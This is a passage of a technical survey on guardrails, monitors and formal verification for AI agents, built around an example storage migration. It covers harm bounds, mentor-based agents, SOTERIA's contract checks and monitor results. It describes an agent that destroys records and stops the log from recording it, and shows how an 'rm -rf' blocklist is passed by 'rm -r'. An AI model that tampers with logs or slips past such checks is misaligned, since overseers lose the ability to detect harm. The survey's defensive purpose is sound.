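Another idea is to use partial theories of the world instead of complete ones. People do this when they imagine how a plan could go wrong without describing everything else that happens. Bengio and colleagues list bounds based on such partial explanations as an open problem. For the migration, the explanation "deletion takes the snapshot with it, and the copy was incomplete" contains all that matters, but someone would have to show how to assign it a weight without a full model.

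### When the record of harm is wrong

A learned notion of harm has a further weakness, because the data contain only *recorded* harm. Suppose a monitoring log marks each migration as a success or a loss. One theory predicts whether records are actually lost, and another predicts whether the log will mark a loss. As long as the log is accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value however much data is collected.

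If the log fails, the data favour the wrong theory. For example, an agent might destroy the records and also prevent the log from recording their destruction. The log entry would then be "success", as the second theory predicted.

The α-set offers some protection. If α is small enough, the set very probably contains both theories for as long as the log has worked. If the first theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, a guardrail that uses the maximum over the set will reject the first attempt to tamper. A guardrail that uses an average might not reject it, because the second theory could have most of the weight. The α-set protects only against a first failure, since the first theory may drop out of the set afterwards.

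### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies an earlier version of the worst-plausible-theory idea, in which the agent itself is cautious. The agent adds theories to a set, in descending order of weight, until their total weight exceeds a number β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest. With the migration's weights, β = 0.9 gives a set of two theories, and β has to be at least 0.99 for the set to include "both".

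Their main safety theorem covers events that nobody has thought to prohibit. For any event E that has not happened yet, we can define a doom theory that agrees with the true theory until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights, c, stays constant. By the same supermartingale argument, the true theory's weight probably never falls far, so the doom theory's weight probably doesn't either. If β is close enough to 1, the doom theory stays in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or hands the decision to a *mentor*, a person or policy known to be safe.

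Let w be the prior weight of the truth. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c w).

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this below 5 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999995.

The argument applies to E as long as a program can recognise it within the time and memory allowed to the theories in the agent's class, even if the designers haven't defined E or don't know about it. This would cover the loss of the encryption key, which nobody in the example thought to mention. But the argument applies equally to harmless events that have never happened before. If nobody has ever deleted a volume on the platform, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the first deletion to the mentor.

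The mentor also prevents the paralysis that the α-guardrail can cause because it can only reject. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero, but they give no time by which either happens. The mentor must be unlikely to cause the disaster. Cohen and Hutter point out that this is different from being able to recognise a disaster in someone else's plan, so a careful operator may be a good mentor but a poor reviewer.

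The theorem allows the agent to behave differently from its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1. The difference is welcome here, but it means that "the mentor would never do this" is a safer guide to single actions than to patterns over many actions.

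### Sets of distributions as hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter still assume that one theory on the list is exactly right. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, relaxes this assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. The set must contain the truth, but the hypothesis doesn't have to describe it exactly. In the earlier example of the swinging posterior, the hypothesis "the tool completes between 10 and 90 per cent of its copies" is true, although neither of the two exact theories was.

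For the migration, an engineer could give a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that the tool copies locked records and 0.05 to the hypothesis that it skips them, and leave open how the tool treats snapshots in both. In the worst case, the migration is harmless under the first hypothesis and certain to cause loss under the second, so the risk is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. This equals the earlier upper limit for flaws whose relation is unknown, and the engineer does not have to invent a probability for A.

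Interval models also use sets of distributions, and infra-Bayesian work adds a theory of learning with them. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandits in which a credal set replaces each ordinary reward distribution. It proves upper bounds on *regret*, the reward an agent loses because it didn't know the best choice from the start. In one special case, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The paper left open when an agent can efficiently run an algorithm that achieves these bounds, and how to extend the results to reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the world.

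Later papers address these questions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a broader class of decisions, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) covers efficient computation, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) covers reinforcement learning.

A limit on regret doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because an agent with low regret may still make serious mistakes early on, as long as it makes few of them later. In a bandit problem, early mistakes don't affect later rounds, but if an agent destroys a company's only records, learning from the mistake won't bring them back. Cohen and Hutter note that such traps, from which an agent can't recover, make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

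### The cost of computation and LawZero's predictor

The migration has four theories and the bandit had 1,024, but nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a list of realistic length. Bengio and colleagues expect trained neural networks to approximate it, a method they call amortised inference. The guardrail must also search for the most pessimistic plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action, and finding the α-set is much harder than approximating the posterior. An error in the approximation can remove the guarantee, especially if the agent learns to exploit that error.

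In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio sees a reason for optimism because the estimates approach the true posterior with more computing power, even if the data stay the same. But a perfectly computed posterior can still give the true theory a low weight. If the migration data contain no information about snapshots, more computing power will leave the weight of "both" at 0.01.

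Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing such an estimator, called Scientist AI. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes a system without goals or memory that estimates the probability that statements are true, and could judge whether another agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for it.

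Their Predictor learns from records that separate facts from claims. A vendor's statement that snapshots survive deletion would be recorded as "the vendor stated this", and the Predictor would have to estimate separately how likely it is to be true. The guardrail divides the odds of harm if the system acts by the odds if it abstains, and withholds the output if the logarithm of this ratio exceeds a threshold. For the migration, the odds of loss are 1 to 99. If the odds are 1 to 9,999 when the agent does nothing, the ratio is 101 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6.

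This guardrail relies on the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories, so the committee objection applies to it unless the threshold is strict enough to compensate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that their safety result is relative to the posterior, and that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. They also still assume that the class contains at least one correct model, arguing that natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length can express every known scientific model.

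The 2026 work also addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor which systematically underestimates harm. Let R be the largest share of Predictors with about the same training error that is dangerous at random initialisation, and let C be the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because a serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small, because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both claims are plausible, but they have not measured R or C. The bound also leaves out ordinary errors caused by too little data or computation, and an error of that kind is what would let the migration through.

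They address approximation error with a requirement called *epistemic caution*. A Predictor violates this requirement by being much more confident than the posterior justifies, for example by estimating the risk at below 1 per cent when the posterior probability is above 2 per cent. They prove, under further assumptions, that violations become vanishingly rare as computation increases, but give no figure for a system of a particular size.

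A trained Predictor's direct estimate of the risk should also equal the sum of its risk estimates under each theory, weighted by the probability it gives that theory. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier language models, which receive no such training, are already consistent in this way. An inconsistent model used as the guardrail could give different verdicts on the same plan depending on how someone phrases the question. Consistency is not enough, because a consistent model could still estimate the migration's risk at 0.01 on a platform where both flaws exist.

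*SAGE* (2026), a design for guardrails on generative AI, uses a risk estimate between the average across theories and the worst theory's estimate. It takes a set of *posteriors* that agree with the evidence, allows for some change in conditions, and uses the highest average loss under any of them. If the evidence shows only that the probability of "both" lies between 0 and 0.05, the migration's risk is 0.05 by this method, compared with 0.01 under the plain average and 1 under the most pessimistic of all four theories. With a ceiling of 0.02, the plan would pass only under the plain average.

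## Handling a plan the check can neither clear nor condemn

If A (deletion removes snapshots) has a probability of 0.2, B (the copying tool skips locked records) has a probability of 0.05, and nobody knows how they are related, the migration's worst-case risk is 0.05, and the plan is undecided under a ceiling of 0.02. It makes sense for the company to consider its options roughly in the order below, because the earlier ones can settle the question, while the later ones limit the damage or give up the task.

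| Option | In the migration | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve the unknown that matters | Delete an empty test volume and see whether its snapshot survives | Needs a harmless way to test |
| Ask a person | Ask the vendor what deletion removes | Takes people's time, and the answer may be wrong |
| Add an observation and a branch | Compare the copy with the original and delete only if they match | The comparison may miss errors |
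| Put reversible steps first | Detach the old volume and delete it a month later | Costs storage and only postpones the deletion |
| Watch execution and stop | Block the deletion until a comparison has succeeded | Useless if the harm has already begun |
| Refuse | Leave the records where they are | The task stays undone, and waiting may be risky too |

### Testing without causing the harm

The plan needs only one of its two safeguards, so proving either A or B false clears it. A test of B has a 95 per cent chance of clearing the plan, and a test of A has an 80 per cent chance. If the company runs the second test only when the first fails to clear the plan, it needs 1.05 tests on average when it starts with B and 1.2 when it starts with A. It may still prefer to start with A, because testing A by deleting an empty volume takes a minute, while testing B with one good copy settles the question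 only if the tool always treats locked records the same way. A test can also raise the worst-case risk, which goes from 0.05 to 0.25 if A turns out to be true.

Some tests could themselves cause the prohibited outcome. Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2022), in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction*, address this problem for a robot that learns how it moves while it is moving. The robot crosses terrain whose slope affects it in an unknown way, and it must reach a goal region without entering a hazard first. The program keeps an interval model of the robot's movements and, before each round of exploration, removes the risky actions:

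1. It marks as failures all states from which the robot cannot satisfy the rule even in the best case.
2. It removes every action whose upper probability limit for reaching a failure is above zero.
3. It marks any state that has no actions left as a failure, and repeats step 2 until nothing changes.

The robot then cycles through the remaining states, and the program uses the new data to narrow the intervals, which may make more actions available. Exploration ends when the guaranteed probability of success is high enough, when even the best-case probability is too low, or when the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds without settling the question.

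In a simulation with 25 regions, the robot could at first use only the two columns on the left. After an average of 15 rounds of 250 steps each, the program found a route with a guaranteed success probability of 1. This was possible partly because the random disturbances had a fixed maximum size. Without a maximum, every region would be reachable with some tiny probability, and step 2 would remove every action. The guarantee also depends on the margin of error for the slope, which Jiang and colleagues chose directly in this test instead of calculating it from their formula.

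In the migration, the same rule would forbid deleting the old volume but allow any number of copies. The agent could therefore learn about B from the real records but would need a test volume to learn about A.

### Choosing what to ask

A person can supply a fact, such as what deletion removes, or a permission, such as whether the agent may pause other programs. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies permissions. Its agent knows exactly what its actions do, but not which side effects the user would mind. The agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until the user permits a change.

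In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes. Asking permission to change every feature would be tedious, so the algorithm first finds the *relevant* features, which are those the best plan would change under some set of permissions. It plans as if every unknown feature were free to change and notes what the plan changes, here the carpet. It then forbids various combinations of the features noted so far and plans again, until no new ones appear. This leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes. The robot doesn't need to ask about the other door or the third box, because no best plan would change them.

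If the agent can ask only once, about a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question of the same size. Suppose a safe version of the migration takes ten hours. The migration would take two hours if the agent could pause the program that locks records, or five if the agent could use an outside storage service, but the agent can ask about only one of these.

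| Question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| May I pause the program? | No, but the storage service was allowed | 10 − 5 = 5 hours |
| May I use the storage service? | No, but pausing was allowed | 10 − 2 = 8 hours |

The agent should ask about pausing the program. In simulations with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler method that built its question greedily did worse when there were many relevant features to choose from.

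This method improves on a safe plan that the agent already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers an agent that has no safe plan and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose there are two routes to a goal. Both need permission 1, which the user would grant with probability 0.5. One route also needs permission 2 and the other permission 3, each of which the user would grant with probability 0.6. An agent that picks the most promising route and first asks about the permission the user is most likely to grant needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about permission 1 first reduces this to 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes. If the answers rule out every route, the agent tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely.

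Both methods assume a correct model of the side effects. If the migration agent's model doesn't include the effect of deletion on snapshots, the agent will never ask whether it may destroy them.

### Removing a plan's assumptions

The agent can also add steps so that the plan works whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. Kakas, Miller and Toni, in *Planning with Incomplete Information*, call a plan *weak* if it reaches its goal in at least one model that fits the available information, and *safe* if it does so in all of them. A weak plan would be safe if the assumptions it depends on were true. Their proposed program, the E-Planner, first finds a weak plan, then looks for every way the goal could still fail and adds actions to block each one.

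In one example, the goal is to have a car's engine running, and turning the key works only if there is petrol. If nobody knows whether there is any, "turn the key" is a weak plan that assumes there is petrol, and filling the tank first makes it safe. In another, one vaccine protects people with blood type O and a second protects everyone else, so a planner that can't change or find out the patient's blood type can give both. The planner can also use indirect evidence. In a third example, the patient's earlier infection shows that at least one of two conditions must be present, so a pair of injections that covers both is enough.

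The migration plan is safe only if A or B is false. The agent can't change how the platform deletes volumes, but before making the copy, it can pause the program that locks the records. The copy is then complete even if B is true, so the plan is safe under all four candidate models.

"Safe" in this work means only that the plan reaches the goal. The planner gives both vaccines because its description lists no side effects, but a real patient might react badly to the wrong one. Pausing a program could similarly interrupt customers' payments. A checker therefore has to test the extended plan against every prohibition again. Kakas and colleagues were still implementing the planner when they described it, and they left plans with observations to later work.

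### Comparing the copy before deletion

The plan can be cleared if the agent deletes the old volume only after a reliable comparison finds the copy complete, and otherwise stops. If the comparison misses 10 per cent of incomplete copies, the worst-case risk falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. This is below the ceiling of 0.02, but the plan would remain undecided under a ceiling of 0.001.

The 10 per cent figure must apply to the kind of incomplete copy that B produces. A comparison tool that also skips locked records might find most damaged files but miss nearly every record that the copying tool skipped. The risk would then stay close to 0.05.

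*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) describes a planner that looks for a branching plan with a probability of success of at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. The planner works on the most probable branches first and can leave unlikely ones unfinished. When the plan must avoid a prohibited outcome, an unfinished branch is acceptable only if stopping there is harmless. The migration meets this condition because the old volume still exists when a comparison fails.

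Their example shows how dependence can weaken a backup. A skier can drive to one of two resorts, trying the second road if the first is closed. The probability of a blizzard is 0.1. Each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so the first road is clear with probability 0.909. If the roads were independent, the second would raise the chance of success to 0.992. But a blizzard usually closes both, so the true figure is 0.919. With ε = 0.05, the plan would pass only if the roads were wrongly assumed to be independent.

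The planner can find out about the blizzard (for instance from the radio), bring about the weather it wants, or act without knowing. If it acts without knowing, a rule stops it from ignoring bad weather reports and checking again until it gets a good one.

The migration plan should similarly require the agent to make a new copy, or stop, after the first mismatch. If each comparison independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing an error, an agent that repeats the comparison until it gets a match has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of accepting an incomplete copy within ten attempts. Goldman and Boddy assume that observations are infallible, so their method would need an extension to handle the comparison's error rate.

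### Reversible steps, shields and refusal

Putting reversible steps first often adds little work or expense, so the agent can do it anyway. The agent could detach the old volume, let the company work from the new server for a month, and only then delete the volume. If anyone notices missing records during that month, the company can still recover them. This doesn't protect records that nobody opens in that time, and the checker must confirm that the first step is reversible, because some platforms might delete detached volumes automatically.

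A *shield* is a separate component that checks each action the agent chooses while the plan runs and replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. A program can generate a shield automatically from a temporal-logic formula, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield needs that formula, a simplified model of the environment, and the agent's inputs and outputs, but no knowledge of how the agent works inside. In that paper's experiments, agents with shields performed at least as well as agents without them, and most learned better.

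To enforce the rule that a successful comparison must come before deletion, the shield only has to record whether one has taken place. To enforce the ban on losing all intact copies, it also needs a model of what deletion does. If that model predicts that snapshots survive, the shield will allow the deletion even when the copy is incomplete. The 2017 paper argues that some model of the environment is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state. A shield therefore has the same gaps as the action model, although it can use observations that were not available when the agent proposed the plan.

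The shield must also act while the prohibited outcome can still be prevented. If nobody can cancel a deletion once the agent has scheduled it for midnight, the shield has to block the scheduling. It also needs a safe alternative at every point. In the migration, the alternative is to stop and keep the old volume. The next section describes SOTERIA, which deals with how a language-model agent recovers after a blocked call.

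If none of these options works, the agent should usually refuse. Refusing isn't always safe, though. Suppose the old disk is failing and has a 10 per cent chance of destroying both the volume and its snapshots this week. The migration's worst-case risk of 5 per cent is then lower than the risk of waiting. A prohibition that covers only harm the agent causes would still rule out the migration, so whoever writes the prohibition has to decide whether harm from inaction counts.

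### Traps and delegation

Some harms can't be discovered safely by trial and error. If the company has no test volume, no documentation and nobody to ask, the only way to learn whether deleting a volume removes its snapshots is to delete one that matters. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state in which the agent keeps losing reward for as long as it runs, whatever it does next.

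In Kosoy's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it earns nothing from then on. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so no learning method does well in both. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no such traps, or that the agent can start again after each episode. Kosoy points out that learning algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they try actions at random.

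The missing information has to come from outside the agent's own trials. One source is prior knowledge, such as documentation, but it helps only if it is correct. Another is a simulator, where the agent can make the mistake harmlessly, but only if the simulator reproduces the dangerous effect. If the programmer of a storage simulator didn't know about A, the simulated snapshots will survive every deletion. A third source is a mentor who already knows how to avoid the trap. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a mentor, but they don't specify how quickly it stops needing help. Kosoy gives bounds for a simpler setting, with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses.

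In Kosoy's method, the agent can act directly or *delegate*, which means letting an advisor choose and carry out the action while the agent watches. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must have more than some minimum probability of taking the best long-term action. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment behaves and how the advisor would act in it. The agent proceeds as follows:

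1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action here under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent acts. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each round and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

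Suppose the agent wants to delete a volume that has a snapshot but no complete copy. Under one hypothesis, snapshots survive deletion and the operator sometimes deletes such volumes. Under the other, snapshots disappear and the operator never deletes such volumes. Because deletion is safe under only the first hypothesis, the agent leaves the decision to the operator. If the operator deletes the volume, this rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can delete such volumes itself next time. If the operator repeatedly makes a complete copy first, the first hypothesis becomes less likely. In both cases the agent gains evidence about whether snapshots survive deletion, without losing any records.

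The agent can't delegate forever, because each delegation is expected to provide at least a certain amount of information about which hypothesis is true, and there is only a limited amount to learn. Let H be the approximate number of rounds that matter to the agent. For large H, the upper bound on the number of delegations grows in proportion to H^(1/4), and the upper bound on the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/H^(1/4). For example, making H 10,000 times larger multiplies the first bound by 10 and divides the second by 10.

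These bounds are too loose to certify a practical system. The bound on average loss grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses and all other factors ignored, H would have to exceed about 10^18 before the bound fell below the largest possible loss. The agent needs to know H in advance, and it discards the true hypothesis with probability up to η(N − 1), after which it may enter a trap. The condition on the advisor may be the hardest to meet, because an operator who doesn't know about A could delete the volume in good faith, and the agent would learn to do the same.

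Later work shows more precisely when a mentor helps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a standard setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. The rate of questions can then approach zero over time, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that also pursue rewards, in environments with infinitely many states. It requires that the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. Like the Lipschitz bounds discussed earlier, this condition is easier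 to justify for a robot than for a storage system.

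## Checking the plans of language-model agents

Language-model agents act mostly by calling tools, which are programs that perform tasks such as booking a flight, writing a file or deleting a storage volume. A checker can record each call with its inputs and result, and test the record against written rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies such rules twice. A verifier tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules before the agent acts, and a monitor checks each call during execution.

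### Contracts and policies

For each new domain, a language model reads the policy documents and tool descriptions and drafts two kinds of rule. A *tool contract* has a precondition, which restricts the tool's inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its result. A *policy specification* is a formula about the sequence of calls. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add missing rules. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of their three test domains and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

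The migration could have these contracts, where v is the old volume:

| Tool call | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| snap = snapshot(v) | v is a volume identifier | snap.status is "available" |
| job = copy(v) | v is a volume identifier | job.status is "finished" or "failed" |
| m = compare(v, job) | job.status is "finished" | m is "match" or "mismatch" |
| r = delete(v) | v is a volume identifier | r.status is "deleted" |

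The earlier rule that a successful comparison must come before deletion becomes

∀ c : delete. ∃ c′ : compare. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.volume = c.volume ∧ c′.result = "match".

Before each deletion, a comparison of the same volume must have returned "match". Policies can also restrict where a value comes from. In one airline example, the refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make it up.

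### The plan as states and guards

The agent's planner writes the plan in a small formal language, as a set of states with transitions between them. A transition can include a tool call, and a *guard* is a condition that must be true before the agent may take it. With the comparison added, the migration looks like this:

| State | Guard | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | none | snap = snapshot(v) | COPY |
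| COPY | none | job = copy(v) | COPIED |
| COPIED | job finished | m = compare(v, job) | COMPARED |
| COPIED | job failed | none | STOP |
| COMPARED | m is "match" | r = delete(v) | DONE |
| COMPARED | m is "mismatch" | none | STOP |

SOTERIA turns the plan into a list of claims and sends them to Dafny, a program that tries to prove such claims automatically. Some of the claims concern contracts. For each state, the system builds a formula Σ that contains everything known about the plan's variables at that point. Each call adds its postcondition to Σ. Before a call with precondition P and guard g, Dafny must prove

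Σ ∧ g ⇒ P.

At COPIED, Σ implies only that the job finished or failed, which isn't enough to prove the precondition of the comparison. With the guard "job finished", the precondition can be proved.

Dafny must also prove that the plan can't get stuck. If COMPARED had a transition for "match" but none for "mismatch", a mismatch would leave the agent without a permitted step, and the proof would fail.

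To check policies, the system adds a call log to the model, recording each call's step number and where each value came from. The comparison rule then becomes a claim about the log at DONE and at STOP. The original three-step plan has a deletion in its log but no comparison, so Dafny rejects it. The planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main tests. If some rules remain unproved, the agent follows the best partly verified plan, and the monitor has to catch any violations.

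Long plans are harder to get right, so the planner can use ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures. The verifier treats each sub-plan as a single tool with its own contract. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Plans cannot contain loops, so an instruction such as "copy again until the comparison succeeds" must be written as a fixed number of attempts.

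### How a contract can hide Unknown A

Suppose the company's written policy is only "never delete a volume without a backup". A reasonable formal version is that every deletion must come after a snapshot of the same volume has returned "available". Dafny can prove that the original migration plan obeys this rule.

If A and B are both true, the snapshot tool returns "available", the copying tool "finished" and the deletion tool "deleted", as they would if neither flaw existed. Every call has satisfied its contract and the policy holds, but no intact copy of the records is left.

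The postcondition of deletion doesn't mention snapshots, so it still holds when the snapshot is lost. After the deletion, Σ still contains "snap.status is available", because the snapshot tool returned that status and no later call has changed the variable. The status was true at step 1 but is no longer true of the platform.

Leaving a property of a new result out of a contract is cautious, because the verifier then allows that property to have any value, which is an over-approximation. Leaving out an effect on something the plan recorded earlier is incautious, because the verifier goes on using the old value and in effect assumes that A is false. Garland and Lesh's notation instead counts the snapshot as at risk until someone states otherwise. An engineer could get the same protection here by having the snapshot tool return the snapshot's location and accepting the snapshot as a backup only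 if it is outside the volume, but would first have to think of A. Accordingly, the first assumption that He and colleagues list for their proofs is that the contracts are faithful.

A run *conforms* if its recorded tool calls obey the contracts and policies. A conforming run can still do harm, as some of SOTERIA's rules for files and databases show. One requires every DELETE query to include a WHERE clause, which normally limits the deletion to certain rows, but a clause that matches every row also passes. Another blocks any terminal command containing "rm -rf" or one of three similar strings. The command "rm -r records" contains none of them, but it deletes the folder "records" and everything in it.

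### Checks during execution

The agent may depart from a verified plan because a language model carries it out. The monitor therefore checks the precondition of each proposed call, provisionally adds the call to the log, and blocks it if the longer log would break a policy. After a block, the agent sees the reason and the steps of the plan that are still open. By default it may make any call that breaks no rule, but a stricter mode limits it to the calls that the plan permits at that point.

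After each call, the monitor compares the result with the postcondition. If the postcondition is false, the run stops immediately. The proof used that postcondition as a premise, so it no longer supports any later step in the plan.

Like any monitor, this protects the records only if it detects the problem before step 3. For example, the copying tool's contract could require the new volume to have as many records as the old one. Under B, that check would fail in time to prevent the deletion. But if the deletion tool's contract required the list of snapshots to stay unchanged, the violation under A would be detected only after the deletion.

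Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor can't enforce these rules by blocking single calls, because the write itself doesn't break the rule. The proof covers these rules in advance, and the monitor checks them again when the task ends.

### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested SOTERIA on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and on 43 tasks involving files, documents and terminals from the Toolathlon benchmark. They used four language models and compared SOTERIA with four baselines: no guardrail, a language model that judges each call, and two monitors that check formal rules without a verified plan.

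SOTERIA had 100 per cent conformance with every model on every benchmark, while no baseline exceeded 93 per cent. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed without breaking a rule, first with its best baseline and then with SOTERIA.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
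| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

On average, SOTERIA's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best baseline. Its perfect conformance is less surprising because the researchers counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative, since a monitor that blocked every action would have perfect conformance but the agent would complete no tasks.

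The monitor improved conformance more than the proofs did. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 74 per cent of runs conformed when the agent followed an unverified plan and 80 per cent when the plan was verified. Adding the monitor raised this to 100 per cent. It also raised the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, even though it blocked calls.

Some of the gains may be smaller than the table suggests, because each entry comes from a single attempt per task. When the researchers ran the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight, SOTERIA averaged 50.8 per cent and the best of the three baselines in that test averaged 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guardrail, but followed every rule in only five of them. With SOTERIA it completed eight. A user who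 considered some of the rules unnecessary might therefore prefer to run the agent without SOTERIA.

### Translating plans from ordinary language

SOTERIA's planner has to write in a formal language, but a planner can also write in ordinary English and have a language model translate the plan for a checker. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on plans from PlanBench, a set of planning problems. The language model turned each plan into a state-transition model and the goal into a temporal-logic formula. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the researchers also asked each language model directly whether the plan was valid.

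| Model and method | Unreadable translations | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formal model | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | none | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, formal model | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, direct answer | none | 99.6% |

Both models were more accurate when they answered the question directly. If an unreadable translation counts as an error, GPT-5's accuracy with the formal model falls to about 89 per cent. But it rejected valid plans more often than it accepted invalid ones, and 99.4 per cent of the plans it passed were valid.

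A formal model still has an advantage over a direct answer, because an engineer can read it and NuSMV can return the exact sequence of steps that breaks a rule. But the result applies only to the model as written. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which a formal model written by GPT-5 passed the check even though it didn't fully represent what the plan was meant to do. The translation errors discussed earlier for prohibitions can therefore occur in plans too.

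The experiment's task was also easier than a safety check in two ways. It involved checking that the plan eventually reaches its goal, whereas a safety check must show that a prohibited outcome never happens. The problem text also stated what each action requires and changes, so the translator didn't have to handle unknown effects. Given the usual description of the migration's tools, even a perfect translator would produce a model in which snapshots survive.

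If an agent's workflow is already written as a program, a checker can analyse it without using a language model to translate it first. AgentProof, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues review, extracts a graph of possible steps from software written with four common agent frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 55 per cent violated a rule about human approval. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. The method works only for workflows laid out in advance, and many agents choose each step as they go.

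### Learning from an agent's past runs

A checker can also predict an agent's behavior from its past runs. ProbGuard, as Dantas and colleagues describe it, uses recorded runs to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which each state leads to others with fixed probabilities. During a new run, it calculates how likely the current state is to lead to a violation and warns if the probability is too high.

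Suppose that in 200 recorded migrations the agent compared the copy with the original 180 times and went straight to deletion 20 times. The chain then gives a probability of 0.1 that the agent, after copying, will delete the volume without a comparison. If the company tolerates at most 0.05, the monitor would warn someone when copying finishes, while the volume still exists.

In driving simulations, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agents still completed 80.4 per cent of their tasks. ProbGuard has statistical bounds on its accuracy, but they depend on having enough runs from the same domain. A related system, AgentGuard, keeps updating its model while the agent works. It uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their results.

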